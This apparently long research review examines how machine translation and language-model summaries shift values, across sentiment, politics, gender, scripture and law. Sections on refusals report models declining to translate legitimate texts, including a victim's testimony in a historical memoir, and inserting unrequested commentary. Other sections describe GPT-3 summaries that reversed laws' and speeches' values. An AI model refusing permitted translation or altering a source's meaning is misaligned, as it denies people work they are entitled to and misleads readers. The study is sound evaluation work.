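Another control keeps the classifier in a single language by translating the text back. Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, compared three versions of each text, all in the same language. With English and Hebrew, they would be:

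- the English original
- the original after machine translation into Hebrew and back
- a machine translation into English of the human-written Hebrew version

The last of these has only been translated out of Hebrew. If a shift appears in the round-trip version but not in this one, it must have arisen in the translation into Hebrew. Back-translation alone could not show which step caused a shift, and the translation out of Hebrew might even undo a shift that a Hebrew reader would have seen.

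Rewording a text within the same language shows how stable its labels are without translation. *Lost in Translation* (2026) examines how models' stereotyping scores change when the test questions are translated into seven languages. As a control, the study also used English questions reworded by machine, and Hindi and Spanish questions reworded within those languages. If a score changes as much after rewording as after translation, the measure is unstable, and translation may not have caused the change.

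A classifier's labels can also skew results in one direction. Hartung and colleagues' Chinese classifier had no "neutral" label, unlike their classifiers for other languages. Without that label, a text that is no longer classified as positive must be classified as negative, so random changes can accumulate in one direction. The researchers suspected this might be why the Chinese results differed most.

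A study that finds no shift needs to show that its tests can detect one, which it can do by adding known shifts to the translations. Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, distorted the stance of translations by graded amounts and confirmed that both McNemar's test and the Z-test responded to the distortions.

### Tests of sentiment and stance

Hartung and colleagues found many shifts but no consistent bias. They tested three open translation systems that predate the spread of chatbots, using TED talks and stories from the news site Global Voices in German, English, Spanish, Hebrew and Chinese. Most comparisons were statistically significant, but with up to 417,000 lines for one language pair, even a trivial difference can be significant. They therefore also checked whether each shift went the same way in both collections, and mostly it did not. For example, one system moved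 German talks toward neutral when translating them into Hebrew but had no such effect on the news stories. Only one shift was consistent, a move toward neutral in Argos Translate's German-to-English translations, and it was not notably large.

This null result deserves weight because the researchers required replication. Without that requirement, they could have published any of the single shifts as a finding. But the English classifier had scored 0.96 (out of 1) on social media posts and only 0.55 on newspaper editorials, so it may have been too crude for argumentative prose. A sentiment test can also miss a reversed stance when the wording is calm.

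Shafiabadi and Yvon measured stance itself in twelve multilingual models, and none of them preserved it reliably in every language direction tested. This is strong evidence against assuming that a good translation model leaves opinions intact. But the finding doesn't distinguish a model that fails in one language direction from a model that fails in all of them, and it doesn't imply that the twelve models shift stance the same way. It is compatible with the null result of 2023, because a model can shift opinions when translating one set of texts from Spanish to English without having a bias that recurs across languages and genres.

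*Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that label drift was concentrated in culturally sensitive material and that labels survived better between similar cultures. Language models encode more cultural knowledge than older statistical tools did, and using that knowledge could make the drift worse, plausibly because a model that adapts a text to its new readers changes what the text conveys. Good marketing translators do this on purpose, but the same adaptation would cause drift in a constitution or a scripture.

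Wu and Piper machine-translated summaries of 14 novels so that each existed in 14 languages, then had 588 people each write down the lesson of one story. Pairs of readers who saw a translation agreed about as closely as pairs who read the story's original language. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers measured agreement by embedding similarity, which is poor at detecting small changes of meaning. Even sharing a language raised the similarity of two readers' lessons by only 0.011, from a base of 0.42, so the measure could easily have missed a modest effect of translation. The study also tested whether readers drifted apart or converged, so it could miss a translation that led all its readers to the same altered lesson.

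### Contested terms and political parties

Political vocabulary offers a sharper test because some words commit a speaker to a side. "Judea and Samaria" and "the West Bank" refer to much the same territory but imply different claims to it. Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, studied how three models, all now old, translated such terms between Hebrew and English. ChatGPT-4 moderated texts in a left-leaning direction when translating into English and showed a right-leaning bias when translating into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the source.

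ChatGPT-4's lean reversed with the direction of translation, whereas a fixed ideology would be expected to produce the same lean both ways. The model seems more likely to be using the usual terms in the target language, though the study doesn't establish the cause. Testing only Hebrew to English would have made the model look left-leaning. Pooling both directions might have shown no lean, because opposite shifts can cancel, as in the case of 21 moves each way. Studies therefore need to keep the results for each direction separate.

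Political wording in the request can also affect how models translate. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight models to translate recipes into a language described only by a word such as "neighbour", "enemy", "aggressor" or "coloniser". Across 17 languages and 15,680 responses, the models chose a language themselves instead of simply declining or asking which one the user meant, and their behaviour varied with the charged word. Recipes take no stance, so these results are not evidence of drift in the text, but they are a good reason to keep political descriptions out of the instructions when testing for drift.

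A model may also serve some speakers better than others. Lerner and Yvon had five open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, translate 23,386 sentences from European Parliament speeches of 2011 in all 420 pairings of 21 languages. Scores from different language pairs are not comparable, so the researchers used only rankings. For each pair of languages, the party group with the worst average score got 0 points, the next got 1, and so on up to 7. This is a Borda count, and a model that treated all eight groups alike would give each an average of about 3.5. These are the averages for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B:

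| Group, roughly from left to right | Ranked by BLEU | Ranked by COMET |
|---|---|---|
| United Left / Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens / European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals (ALDE) | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 |
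| Members without a group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

Translation quality was high for the large mainstream groups and low for the far left and the members without a group, so it did not rise or fall steadily from left to right. The order was much the same with the other four models. The Greens ranked near the middle on BLEU but near the bottom on COMET.

Parties talk about different topics, and some topics are harder to translate, which could explain differences in translation quality between parties. Lerner and Yvon controlled for topic, using the parliamentary committee concerned as a proxy, and still found an effect of party in 288 of the 420 language pairs by BLEU and 411 by COMET. A similar check on the original language of the speech gave almost the same counts.

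The gaps in the ranking were small. In translations into English, the Socialists' speeches scored 41.6 on BLEU and the United Left's 39.8. No people checked the translations, and the researchers ask for human judgments before anyone acts on the result. The scores also measure translation quality rather than political stance, and a clumsier translation of a left-wing speech isn't necessarily more centrist. If the pattern extended to normative texts, though, translations of writings from outside the mainstream would contain more random drift than others, and their readers would have a less accurate idea of what those traditions require.

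### Refusals and added commentary

The GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide, reports in *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* that language models routinely refused to translate mainstream articles on the grounds that the story conflicted with their developer's values. The models also softened the tone, for instance by turning "Bidenomics" into "President Biden's economic policies". Some inserted comments, such as a sentence in the middle of a Russian government statement calling the statement false. The post doesn't name the models or give counts, so it doesn't show how common these behaviors are. *ETHICA-MT* (2026), a benchmark of ethical conflicts in translation, found that current models mostly default to representing the source faithfully.

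In *LLMs for Translation* (2025), Tekgürler counted how often Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to translate sentences from the memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman soldier who spent 11 years as a captive in Austria. After two attempts, 174 of 755 sentences (23 percent) had no translation. Because the rarity of Ottoman Turkish might have explained the refusals, she repeated the test with a German version of the book, and 19 percent of the sentences were still missing. The blocked passages clustered in the parts about capture, flight and sexual relationships, so the content was the likely cause.

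The problem was more a safety filter than the model's grasp of the language. One blocked sentence mentioned a blacksmith's workshop, and the Ottoman word for workshop means "brothel" in modern Turkish. With the filter off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge". Another blocked passage was an eyewitness account of soldiers murdering Muslims while officers tried to stop them. Even with the adjustable settings off, the model did not translate a 15-year-old girl's one-line statement that she had been sexually assaulted, which a court or human rights investigator would need.

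Rates on ordinary text are much lower. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports empty answers for 0.55 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 0.12 percent of those to PaLM-2. Whether a sentence triggered the filter also depended on the target language. One English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered the filter in Czech.

Asking a model to translate faithfully can make it refuse more often. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate more social media posts, up to 8 percent of them in two collections, when the instructions included guidelines such as keeping the profanity. A strict prompt could also make a model more likely to refuse a harsh passage of scripture. Fine-tuning for translation seems to reduce refusals. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned this way refused toxic text less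 often than the ordinary version in every language tested.

All of these models are at least a year old, and a new one needs its own count of refusals. Refusals should stay in the results, in a separate column broken down by the kind of clause. Suppose a model translates 180 of a criminal code's 200 clauses with no lean and returns nothing for the other 20, all of them on sexual offences. If the researcher drops the blanks, McNemar's test will show no shift, although readers of the translation have lost every clause that protects victims of those crimes. Tekgürler warns that software that moves on to the next sentence after an error will also hide the gap from readers.

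### Gender, and laws written in the masculine

Gender bias is the best-studied bias in machine translation. Many languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian, have a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English has to add a gender that the source doesn't state. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, gave Google Translate simple sentences about occupations in 12 languages. For jobs in science and technology, male pronouns significantly outnumbered female ones in all 12 languages. For legal jobs, they did so in all except Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Basque.

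Choosing a baseline for such a test requires a value judgment. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020), a study of Hungarian sentences such as "ő egy orvos" ("he or she is a doctor"), argues for using several reference points. If 40 percent of a country's doctors are women and a system writes "she" 40 percent of the time, the output matches the workforce but falls short of an equal split between "he" and "she". Neither standard is right for a statute, because a rule about doctors applies to every doctor.

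Sant and colleagues found in 2024 that language models showed more gender bias than dedicated translation engines and often defaulted to masculine forms, according to *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025). Better prompts reduced the bias by up to 12 percent. Sayeedi and colleagues also tested open models, and their software flagged 265 cases of gender bias and 798 of cultural bias. It flagged a translation when a listed word appeared in only one of the two versions and their overall similarity was low. The total can't show a direction because an added "he" and a lost "he" count the same. None of this work covers the frontier models of late 2026. It is well established that older systems default to masculine forms when the source leaves gender open, most strongly for stereotypically male jobs.

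Gender is more complicated to translate in statutes than in sentences about doctors, because many laws use masculine words for everyone and many legal systems have a rule that such words include women. If a model translates a neutral Finnish pronoun as "he", a lawyer who knows the rule may understand that the law still covers everyone, while an ordinary reader may conclude that a right belongs only to men. Changing masculine words in an older law to "they" can also mislead, because some of those laws meant only men.

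Even the people bound by a law may disagree about whether its words for people include women. The Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden took the words for citizens in its constitution to mean only men when it came to voting, until Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court held in 1990 that they included women. In 1989, "men" would have described how the canton applied its constitution more accurately than "men and women", but by 1991 it would have been wrong.

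Researchers therefore need to check whom each clause covers as well as count pronouns. Annotators with legal knowledge should label each source clause as covering everyone, men only, or unclear, and ordinary readers should do the same for the translation. Researchers can then compare the number of shifts from "everyone" to "men only" with the number in the other direction. Since most modern clauses cover everyone, the sample needs extra clauses that apply only to men, such as those in the conscription laws of several countries. Without them, a model that replaced every "he" with "they" would get a perfect score, even though its translations of conscription laws would extend compulsory military service to women.

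## Comparing model translations of scripture with several human ones

Verse 4:34 of the Quran tells husbands how they may respond to serious misconduct by a wife. Most translators render the verb for the last of the three steps as "strike" or "beat". Abdullah Yusuf Ali, whose 1934 English version is still widely read, wrote "beat them (lightly)", although the Arabic has no word for "lightly". Laleh Bakhtiar's 2007 version has "go away from them". If Yusuf Ali's version were the only reference, a model would score higher for including "lightly" than for leaving it out.

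Researchers have still often used a single human translation as the reference. *Quranic text translation in the age of AI* compares four AI tools' translations of ten verses with Yusuf Ali's, and *The Accuracy of Chatgpt In Translating The Qur’an* uses Abdullah Basmeih's Malay translation.

The Pali canon, the scripture of Theravada Buddhism, shows how far good translations can differ. For *bhikkhu*, a member of the Buddha's order, Bhikkhu Bodhi keeps the Pali word, Thanissaro Bhikkhu writes "monk" and Bhikkhu Sujato writes "mendicant", partly to avoid associations with other religions. Translators have rendered *dukkha*, a central term of Buddhist doctrine, as "suffering", "stress" and "unsatisfactoriness". When Metzger and Phophichit compared the three translators' versions of 1,700 passages by embedding similarity, Sujato's averaged only 0.859 against Thanissaro's. Few scholars would take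 that score as evidence that Sujato translates badly. A researcher who uses all three versions as references can compare how much a model's translation differs from them with how much they differ from one another.

### Normalized drift

Normalized drift is a rendering's distance from the average of several human translations, divided by those translations' own average distance from it. An embedding model first turns the three human versions into points *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ and the model's version into a point *m*. If *c* is the average of the three human points, then

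normalized drift = |*m* − *c*| / [(|*r*₁ − *c*| + |*r*₂ − *c*| + |*r*₃ − *c*|) / 3]

Suppose the human versions lie 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 from their average, so the typical distance is 0.20. A model's version that lies 0.35 from that average scores 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75. If the translators had disagreed more, with a typical distance of 0.35, the same model output would score 1.0. Dividing by the typical human distance adjusts for passages that competent people read in very different ways.

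A score of 1.0 is a stricter standard than it looks, because each human version helped to set the average and so lies closer to it than an outsider would. Imagine a fourth scholar whose version is as far from each of the other three as they are from one another, a distance *d*. The three lie *d*/√3 from their average and the fourth lies *d*√(2/3) from it, so the fourth scholar scores

√(2/3) / (1/√3) = √2 ≈ 1.41

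This scholar is no more unusual than the others. With ten references instead of three, the equivalent score would be about 1.11. Real translations are not so evenly spaced, so a researcher should measure the human score directly by leaving out one translator at a time and scoring both that translation and the model's against the rest.

Normalized drift measures how far a translation is from the human ones, but not in which direction. Two models could score 1.75 on the same verse, one because its translation is more devotional than the human ones and the other because its translation is more secular.

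### The audit of the Pali canon

*From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) used normalized drift to decide which translations to check. In May 2026, four models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each translated the 1,700 passages. Of the 6,800 translations, 1,203 scored above 1.5.

Three other models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max) then judged each of the 1,203 against the Pali and the three human versions, without knowing which model had written it. An error was minor if a careful translator would correct it but the main meaning was still recoverable, and major if it would materially mislead a reader who had only that translation. The majority label counted. The last column below is calculated from the results for each model, leaving out Grok 4.3.

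| Normalized drift | Translations | Valid variation | Minor error | Major error | Major error without Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 | 726 | 79.9% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| 2.0–3.0 | 353 | 68.6% | 17.8% | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| Above 3.0 | 124 | 34.7% | 13.7% | 51.6% | 7.1% |

About 80 percent of the translations in the lowest band were valid, so treating every outlier as a mistake would have misclassified most of them. This is unsurprising, since an ordinary fourth scholar might score about 1.41.

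Grok 4.3 accounts for almost all of the steep rise in major errors. It wrote 61 of the 64 translations with drift above 3.0 that contained a major error. The other three models had three major errors among 42 translations in that band, which is too few to establish a rate but doesn't suggest that their worst errors cluster there. High drift predicted major errors well in Grok's translations but weakly, if at all, in the others'.

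The types of error help to explain this. Omitted or truncated text was the most common major error, with 52 cases, 48 of them produced by Grok. The next most common were wrong doctrinal terms (35), confusion about who does what to whom (22), added content (20) and reversed negation (18). Missing text probably changes an embedding a lot, whereas swapping two people may hardly change it.

In one verse, the daughters of Māra, the tempter, promise to capture the Buddha and bring him under their father's power. Grok's version, which scored 2.48, has them telling Māra "we will bind you", which makes their father the captive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same mistake. In another verse, a monk explains that he cannot postpone his practice because he does not know his time. An accurate translation of that verse scored 4.67, apparently because its wording was terse.

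To check the judges, one of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, labeled errors in 300 translations from across the range of drift. He found major errors in 1 percent of translations with drift below 1.0, 2 percent of those between 1.0 and 2.0, and 22 percent of those above 2.0. Minor errors were common at every level of drift, appearing even in 14 percent of the translations closest to the human average. The judges caught 10 of the 15 major errors he found, but only 37 of the 73 errors overall.

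The sample also suggests how many major errors the audit missed. Three of the 200 translations below 1.5 had major errors. At that rate, the 5,597 translations that nobody reviewed would contain about 80 major errors, in addition to the 169 that the judges found. Because the sample is small, the number missed could plausibly be from 30 to 240.

The design has several weaknesses. The judges and the human checker could all see each translation's drift score, so errors may rise with drift partly because they expected to find more. All the human labels come from one person. As in Metzger and Phophichit's benchmark, the models saw each passage without its context. All three human versions are free online, so a model may score low drift partly by recalling them. The three translators are all Buddhist monks writing modern English, so the score doesn't count an interpretive leaning as drift if all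 three share it.

In 132 of the 150 passages with at least one major error, only one model made such an error. Comparing a model's translation with a second model's might therefore be an easy way to catch many of its mistakes, although the judges did not check the other models' translations that scored below 1.5.

### Whose version a model resembles

Metzger and Phophichit came closer to measuring a lean in their earlier study. They had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate the same passages in January and February 2026 and recorded which of the three translators each output resembled most.

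Eight of the ten models were closest to Bodhi's translation, in 63 to 74 percent of passages. Metzger and Phophichit suspect that models are converging on a style close to the most academically conventional version. They worry about "interpretive flattening", in which people who read only AI translations see one interpretation instead of the several that human scholars offer.

The counts are weaker evidence that the models lean toward Bodhi than they seem. Bodhi's version is the closest to the average of the three, and Sujato's and Thanissaro's are each closer to Bodhi's than to each other. An independent human translation would therefore probably also be closest to Bodhi's most of the time by this measure. A study needs to measure how often that happens before it can conclude that the models favor Bodhi.

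The exceptions are more informative because they go against the tendency toward the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearest to Sujato in 48.6 percent of passages, and Gemini 3 Pro split almost evenly between Sujato (42.1 percent) and Bodhi (44.5 percent). Either model may have been trained on a lot of Sujato's work, since he has released it for anyone to reuse, or may tend toward plain modern English.

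The later audit gives some support to the worry about flattening. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had average drift scores between 1.11 and 1.17, well below the 1.41 expected of an ordinary fourth scholar, so they stayed closer to the middle than an independent translator probably would. The models could also have scored this low because they remembered the three published versions.

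### Finding errors without a human translation

Most of the world's religious literature does not have three translations into any one language. In a 2026 follow-up, Metzger tested five ways of finding likely errors without a human translation. Three cheaper models translated 15,493 Pali passages, and Metzger used Sujato's English translation only afterwards, to help label the errors.

The five warning signs were the difficulty of the Pali, the embedding distance between the Pali and the English, disagreement among the three models, loss of the original wording when a model translated the English back into Pali, and a quality score from 0 to 100 given by a panel of stronger models. The panel's score was the best at detecting major errors. Metzger measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen translation with a major error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen translation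 without one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

The panel reached an AUC of 0.970, but this overstates its performance because the three models that gave the scores (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had also labeled the errors that the scores were supposed to predict. Against Metzger's own labels for 500 translations, many of them chosen as difficult cases, the AUC was still high, at 0.924. A panel of models no stronger than the translators reached only 0.789 on the same labels. This matters because someone who already translates with the best available model has no stronger one to check it.

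The signs that are easier to measure can help reviewers decide where to look first. If reviewers ranked the translations by both source difficulty and disagreement among models, the riskiest fifth would contain an estimated 61 percent of the major errors. Adding back-translation to the ranking helped little.

By the labeling panel's standard, about 2.9 percent of all the translations had a major error and 9.3 percent a minor one. The minor-error figure is probably too high, since the panel counted minor errors in many translations that Metzger considered valid. Neither figure shows whether the errors favored any school of Buddhist thought.

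### How far a translator intervenes

Another approach replaces the human average with the most literal rendering available. An interlinear translation prints an equivalent under each word of the original, in the original order, and makes no attempt at fluent prose. Rapacz and Smywiński-Pohl (2026), in *Degree Zero of Translation*, treat this as a near-neutral baseline for the New Testament. They embed a chapter of a translation and the same chapter of the interlinear text, and subtract one from the other:

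*V*(intervention) = *V*(translation) − *V*(interlinear)

The length of the resulting vector measures how much the translator has restructured, adapted or reinterpreted the text.

They tested the measure on 74 human translations from *Targum* (2026), their collection of 657 New Testament translations. The 74 were published since 1900 in English, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish, and had been sorted into four groups before the test. Literal versions translate word for word, formal ones allow the changes that grammar requires, dynamic ones put meaning ahead of structure, and paraphrases adapt most freely.

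In English and French, the measure put the four groups in that order. In the other three languages, it generally separated the stricter translations from the freer ones but could not distinguish every group. It distinguished the two translations in 90 percent of English pairs, 69 percent of French pairs and about half of the pairs in the other languages.

This method needs only one baseline text, so it would suit a scripture that has few translations. But the baseline is not perfectly neutral, since even a word-for-word translator must choose among possible words. Translators also work from different editions of the Greek, and the measure counts a verse missing from one edition as the translator's intervention.

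Rapacz and Smywiński-Pohl did not test any translation by a model. A researcher could add one and learn, for instance, that a model translates more freely than the New Revised Standard Version. It would be harder to learn how the model departs from the Greek, because the paraphrase group includes translations that depart far from it in different directions. *The Message* retells the text in colloquial American English, while the *Orthodox Jewish Bible* fills it with Hebrew and Yiddish terms.

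*Characterizing the Effects of Translation on Intertextuality using Multilingual Embedding Spaces* (2025), a study of links within the Bible, comes closer to measuring drift toward a particular doctrine. Christian theologians have long stressed the continuity between the Hebrew Bible and the New Testament, and translators can strengthen it by using the same word in both. McGovern, Sirin and Lippincott took pairs of verses that scholars and readers had linked, and divided their average similarity by that of pairs in which one verse had been swapped for another from the same chapter. For links between the two Testaments, the ratio was 1.31 in the ancient Greek, 1.69 in a human English translation and 1.48 in a translation by Aya 23, an open model with eight billion parameters.

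The paper concludes that human translators amplify these links while the machine is more neutral. The evidence is thin, because the margins of error for the two English ratios overlap and Aya's translations were sometimes incoherent. The main example, Isaiah 43:25, is also flawed. The English has "sins" where the Greek version does not, which makes the verse sound more like Hebrews 8:12, but the English quoted is the King James wording, which follows the Hebrew, and the Hebrew has "sins". Comparing a translation with a text its translator did not use makes differences between the source texts look like interpretive drift.

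### Similar sentiment, different doctrine

Before chatbots were common, researchers compared human translations of scripture by their emotional tone. *Semantic and sentiment analysis of selected Bhagavad Gita translations* (Chandra and Kulkarni, 2022) compared three English versions of the Gita, a Hindu scripture in which the god Krishna advises the warrior Arjuna before a battle. The researchers used BERT, an early language model, trained on tweets labeled with ten sentiments. The wording of the three versions varied widely, but their sentiment and embeddings were mostly similar, and the researchers concluded that their messages were too. Others later applied the same approach to English translations of the Sermon on the Mount.

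These studies are now mainly of historical interest, and their conclusion about the message does not follow, because passages with the same tone can differ in meaning. One of the three Gita versions goes back to Mohandas Gandhi, who read the battle as a conflict within the human heart and drew a lesson of non-violence. Bal Gangadhar Tilak and other leaders of the independence movement read Krishna's advice as supporting a sacred duty to fight British rule. A line urging Arjuna to stand up and fight has the same stirring tone on either reading. "A virgin shall conceive" and "a young woman shall conceive" also match in tone, but the choice between them has divided Christians and Jews for centuries.

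Translations can also differ in tone when their intended meaning is the same. "Life is suffering" is gloomier than "life is stressful", but both may be attempts to convey the same Buddhist teaching. Chandra and Kulkarni also removed the translators' commentaries, where Gandhi made his interpretation explicit.

### A test with disputed words

The most direct way to look for a doctrinal lean is to list the words whose translation divides religious traditions, and count whose reading a model follows. The disputed words could include these:

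| Passage | Competing readings | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Isaiah 7:14 | "virgin" or "young woman" | Whether the verse foretells the birth of Jesus |
| Romans 16:1 | Phoebe is a "deacon" or a "servant" | Whether women held office in the early church |
| Quran 4:34 | "strike them" or "leave them" | What a husband may do to his wife |
| Quran 48:10 | God's "hand" or God's "power" | Whether to keep physical descriptions of God as worded |

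Scholars from each tradition should agree on the list and the readings before anyone runs a model. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, an evaluation of Islamic texts written by models, recommends panels of three to five scholars from different legal schools and regions, which would also work here. The dictionary meanings on the list should not all favor the same tradition, or an accurate model would look biased. In Isaiah 7:14, for example, the Hebrew word *ʿalmah* means a young woman, and "virgin" comes from the ancient Greek translation that the Gospel of Matthew quotes. A model that writes "young woman" may be following the dictionary rather than Jewish tradition.

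Other verses with the same word are a useful control. In Genesis 24:43, *ʿalmah* describes Rebekah, and little doctrine depends on how it is translated. A model that writes "young woman" there and "virgin" in Isaiah is varying its translation by verse. It may be following Christian interpretation or recalling a famous verse. Instructing it to translate strictly from the Hebrew could help show how easily the choice changes.

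Suppose the list has 60 words, and a model translates each one five times and we count its most frequent reading. That reading matches tradition A for 34 words and tradition B for 14. For the other 12, the model leaves the question open, perhaps by keeping the original term or giving both readings in a note. If the two traditions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 14 would occur about 0.6 percent of the time.

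The model's choices can be compared with those in published English translations as well as with an equal split. If the published translations also follow tradition A for about 70 percent of the decided words, the model's 34 out of 48 is typical. In that case the model reproduces the existing balance, though its readers still mostly get tradition A's readings. A report should therefore give both comparisons. It should also give the number of words left open, because readers can't tell that another reading exists if the model always chooses one.

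No published study seems to make such a count for a current model. Two works address the question most directly. *Theological Bias in AI-Generated and AI-Checked Translations* (Lindsley, 2025) examines differences in models' Bible translation choices and theological assessments. *Interpreting Anthropomorphic Qur'anic Verses through Artificial Intelligence* (Rohim, Hidayat and Arfan) compares how ChatGPT and Gemini translate verses that describe God in human terms, where translators have to weigh the literal meaning against established theology. The other evidence consists of isolated examples. A reviewer working with Sayeedi and colleagues noticed that a model had used "Jesus" where the reference had "Christ", which made a theological sentence slightly more neutral, but one substitution cannot show a tendency.

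There is more evidence about how chatbots explain scripture. Bible Society, a Christian charity, examined five popular chatbots and found that they most often reflected US evangelical approaches, according to Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots*. Premier Christian News adds that they tended to be conservative on sexuality and that the material behind each bot strongly influenced its answers. By contrast, *Uncovering Theological and Ethical Biases in LLMs* reports a progressive bias when older models such as GPT-4 Turbo wrote new texts based on the Ten Commandments and the Book of Jonah.

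The models and the tasks differed, so both findings may be right. Neither predicts what a model will do when asked to translate a verse. Meanwhile, Scientific American reports that language technology is already speeding up Bible translation, including through the Greek Room, a project that computer scientists at the University of Southern California launched in 2023.

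## Checking summaries of laws and political texts

Unlike a Bible translator, who has to render every verse, someone who summarizes a statute leaves most of it out, and what they omit can change which values the law seems to serve. The two summaries of the assembly clause were equally faithful, but one stressed liberty and the other order. An audit of summaries therefore has to record the omitted provisions and check whether they have something in common.

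### How to audit a summary

The auditor works through five steps:

1. Split the source into numbered provisions, keeping each rule together with its conditions and exceptions.
2. Note the value each provision protects and, where the text ranks two values, which one comes first. Use only the words that the summarizer will receive.
3. Decide which provisions a good summary of the chosen length has to include.
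4. Mark each provision in the summary as kept, dropped, softened, strengthened or reversed.
5. List every statement in the summary that matches no provision. These are the additions.

The auditor should finish the first three steps before reading any summary, because a striking output can change how a person reads the source.

In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to summarize the opening principles of an Australian firearms law. Australia had tightened its gun laws in 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur. One of the six summaries included a warning that the government wanted to ban automatic and semi-automatic weapons and would end up confiscating every gun.

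| Provision in the source | Value it puts first | Result in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a gun is a privilege, subject to an overriding need for public safety | Safety over ownership | Reversed: owning a gun is part of a right to self-defense |
| Strict controls on possession and use | Safety | Kept, but as a threat to resist |
| Safe and responsible storage | Safety | Dropped |
| A national approach to gun control | Uniform rules | Dropped |
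| (no such provision) | | Added: a forecast of confiscation and advice to lobby against "this bill" |

The additions matter most here. A faithfulness checker would flag the forecast of confiscation, but a single low score would not show that the summary had turned the text of a law into a campaign message against that law.

One bad summary can't establish a pattern, so the auditor repeats the steps on many laws and counts the marks for each value. People also drop provisions when they summarize, and may drop some kinds more than others. In this invented audit of 50 laws, a model and a group of lawyers wrote summaries of the same length.

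| | Liberty provisions dropped (of 150) | Safety provisions dropped (of 150) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 45 (30%) | 75 (50%) | 20 points |
| Lawyers | 60 (40%) | 72 (48%) | 8 points |

The model's gap is well beyond chance, with a 95 percent margin of about 11 points either way. Someone who reads only the model's summaries will read more about liberty than about safety. The lawyers' summaries have a smaller gap in the same direction, perhaps because many safety provisions deal with minor administrative details. The model's gap is 12 points larger than the lawyers', with a margin of about 16, so this audit can't show that the model's summaries favor liberty more than people's do. Auditing four times as many laws would cut that margin to about 8 points.

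Those margins are correct only if the provisions are independent, and they aren't, because a summary that concentrates on one part of a law will drop several neighbouring provisions together. A safer method is to draw 50 laws at random from the sample, allowing repeats, recalculate the excess, and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives a margin that accounts for the grouping of provisions within laws.

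### The values in GPT-3's summaries

The firearms summary is one of several in the study by Johnson and colleagues, the most direct attempt to observe values changing as a model summarizes laws and political texts. They ran the study between June and October 2021, over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A first version appeared in March 2022, so the findings are much older than the 2026 publication date suggests.

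The researchers were citizens or residents of ten countries. Each chose laws, speeches or philosophical works from places they knew, preferring texts whose values differed from those of most Americans. They used two ready-made OpenAI prompts, "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") and one that asked for a summary a second grader could follow. They ran English texts six times and texts in other languages usually more. The whole team then discussed the outputs and compared the changes with sources such as the World Values Survey.

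| Source | Runs | Summaries that kept the values |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 |
| Passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | 20 | 6 |

In the remaining run on the firearms law, the output blamed Australia's Greens party. The survey figures fit the idea that the plea for gun rights came from American opinion. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 69.5 percent of Americans and 51.2 percent of Australians chose freedom. Americans were also more likely to say they had carried a weapon for security (28.3 percent, compared with 4.7 percent of Australians).

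In the passage, de Beauvoir mocks the average Western man's ideal of a woman who submits freely but argues just enough to make his victory feel earned. One summary turned this into dating advice that "nice guys" are boring and women prefer dangerous men. Another stated that men want equals while women want superiors, and repeated itself until it ran out of space. A French output copied the passage and added that the text was a call to rape.

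The French prompt also needed a gendered word for "pupil". With the feminine form, GPT-3 copied the passage unchanged. With the masculine form, it inserted a *ne*, so that the ideal woman did not submit freely. This one small word reversed the meaning of a sentence that otherwise looked like a perfect copy. One pair of outputs is too little to show that the gender of the prompt made the difference.

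Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, was defending her decision to admit large numbers of refugees. In some of GPT-3's summaries, the speaker called for limits on immigration, partly "for humanitarian reasons", or insisted that Germany must decide who comes. In one, the speaker argued for helping refugees so that they would not become dangerous. Johnson and colleagues count ten outputs with changed values and five that were nonsensical or irrelevant. With the six faithful ones, that makes 21 outputs from 20 runs, so at least one figure is wrong or one output has two labels. Either way, under a third of the summaries were faithful.

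GPT-3 also handled some languages poorly. About 93 percent of its training text was English, and its summaries of a Lithuanian president's speech on Soviet deportations got the history badly wrong. These errors look more like a lack of ability than a bias toward other values.

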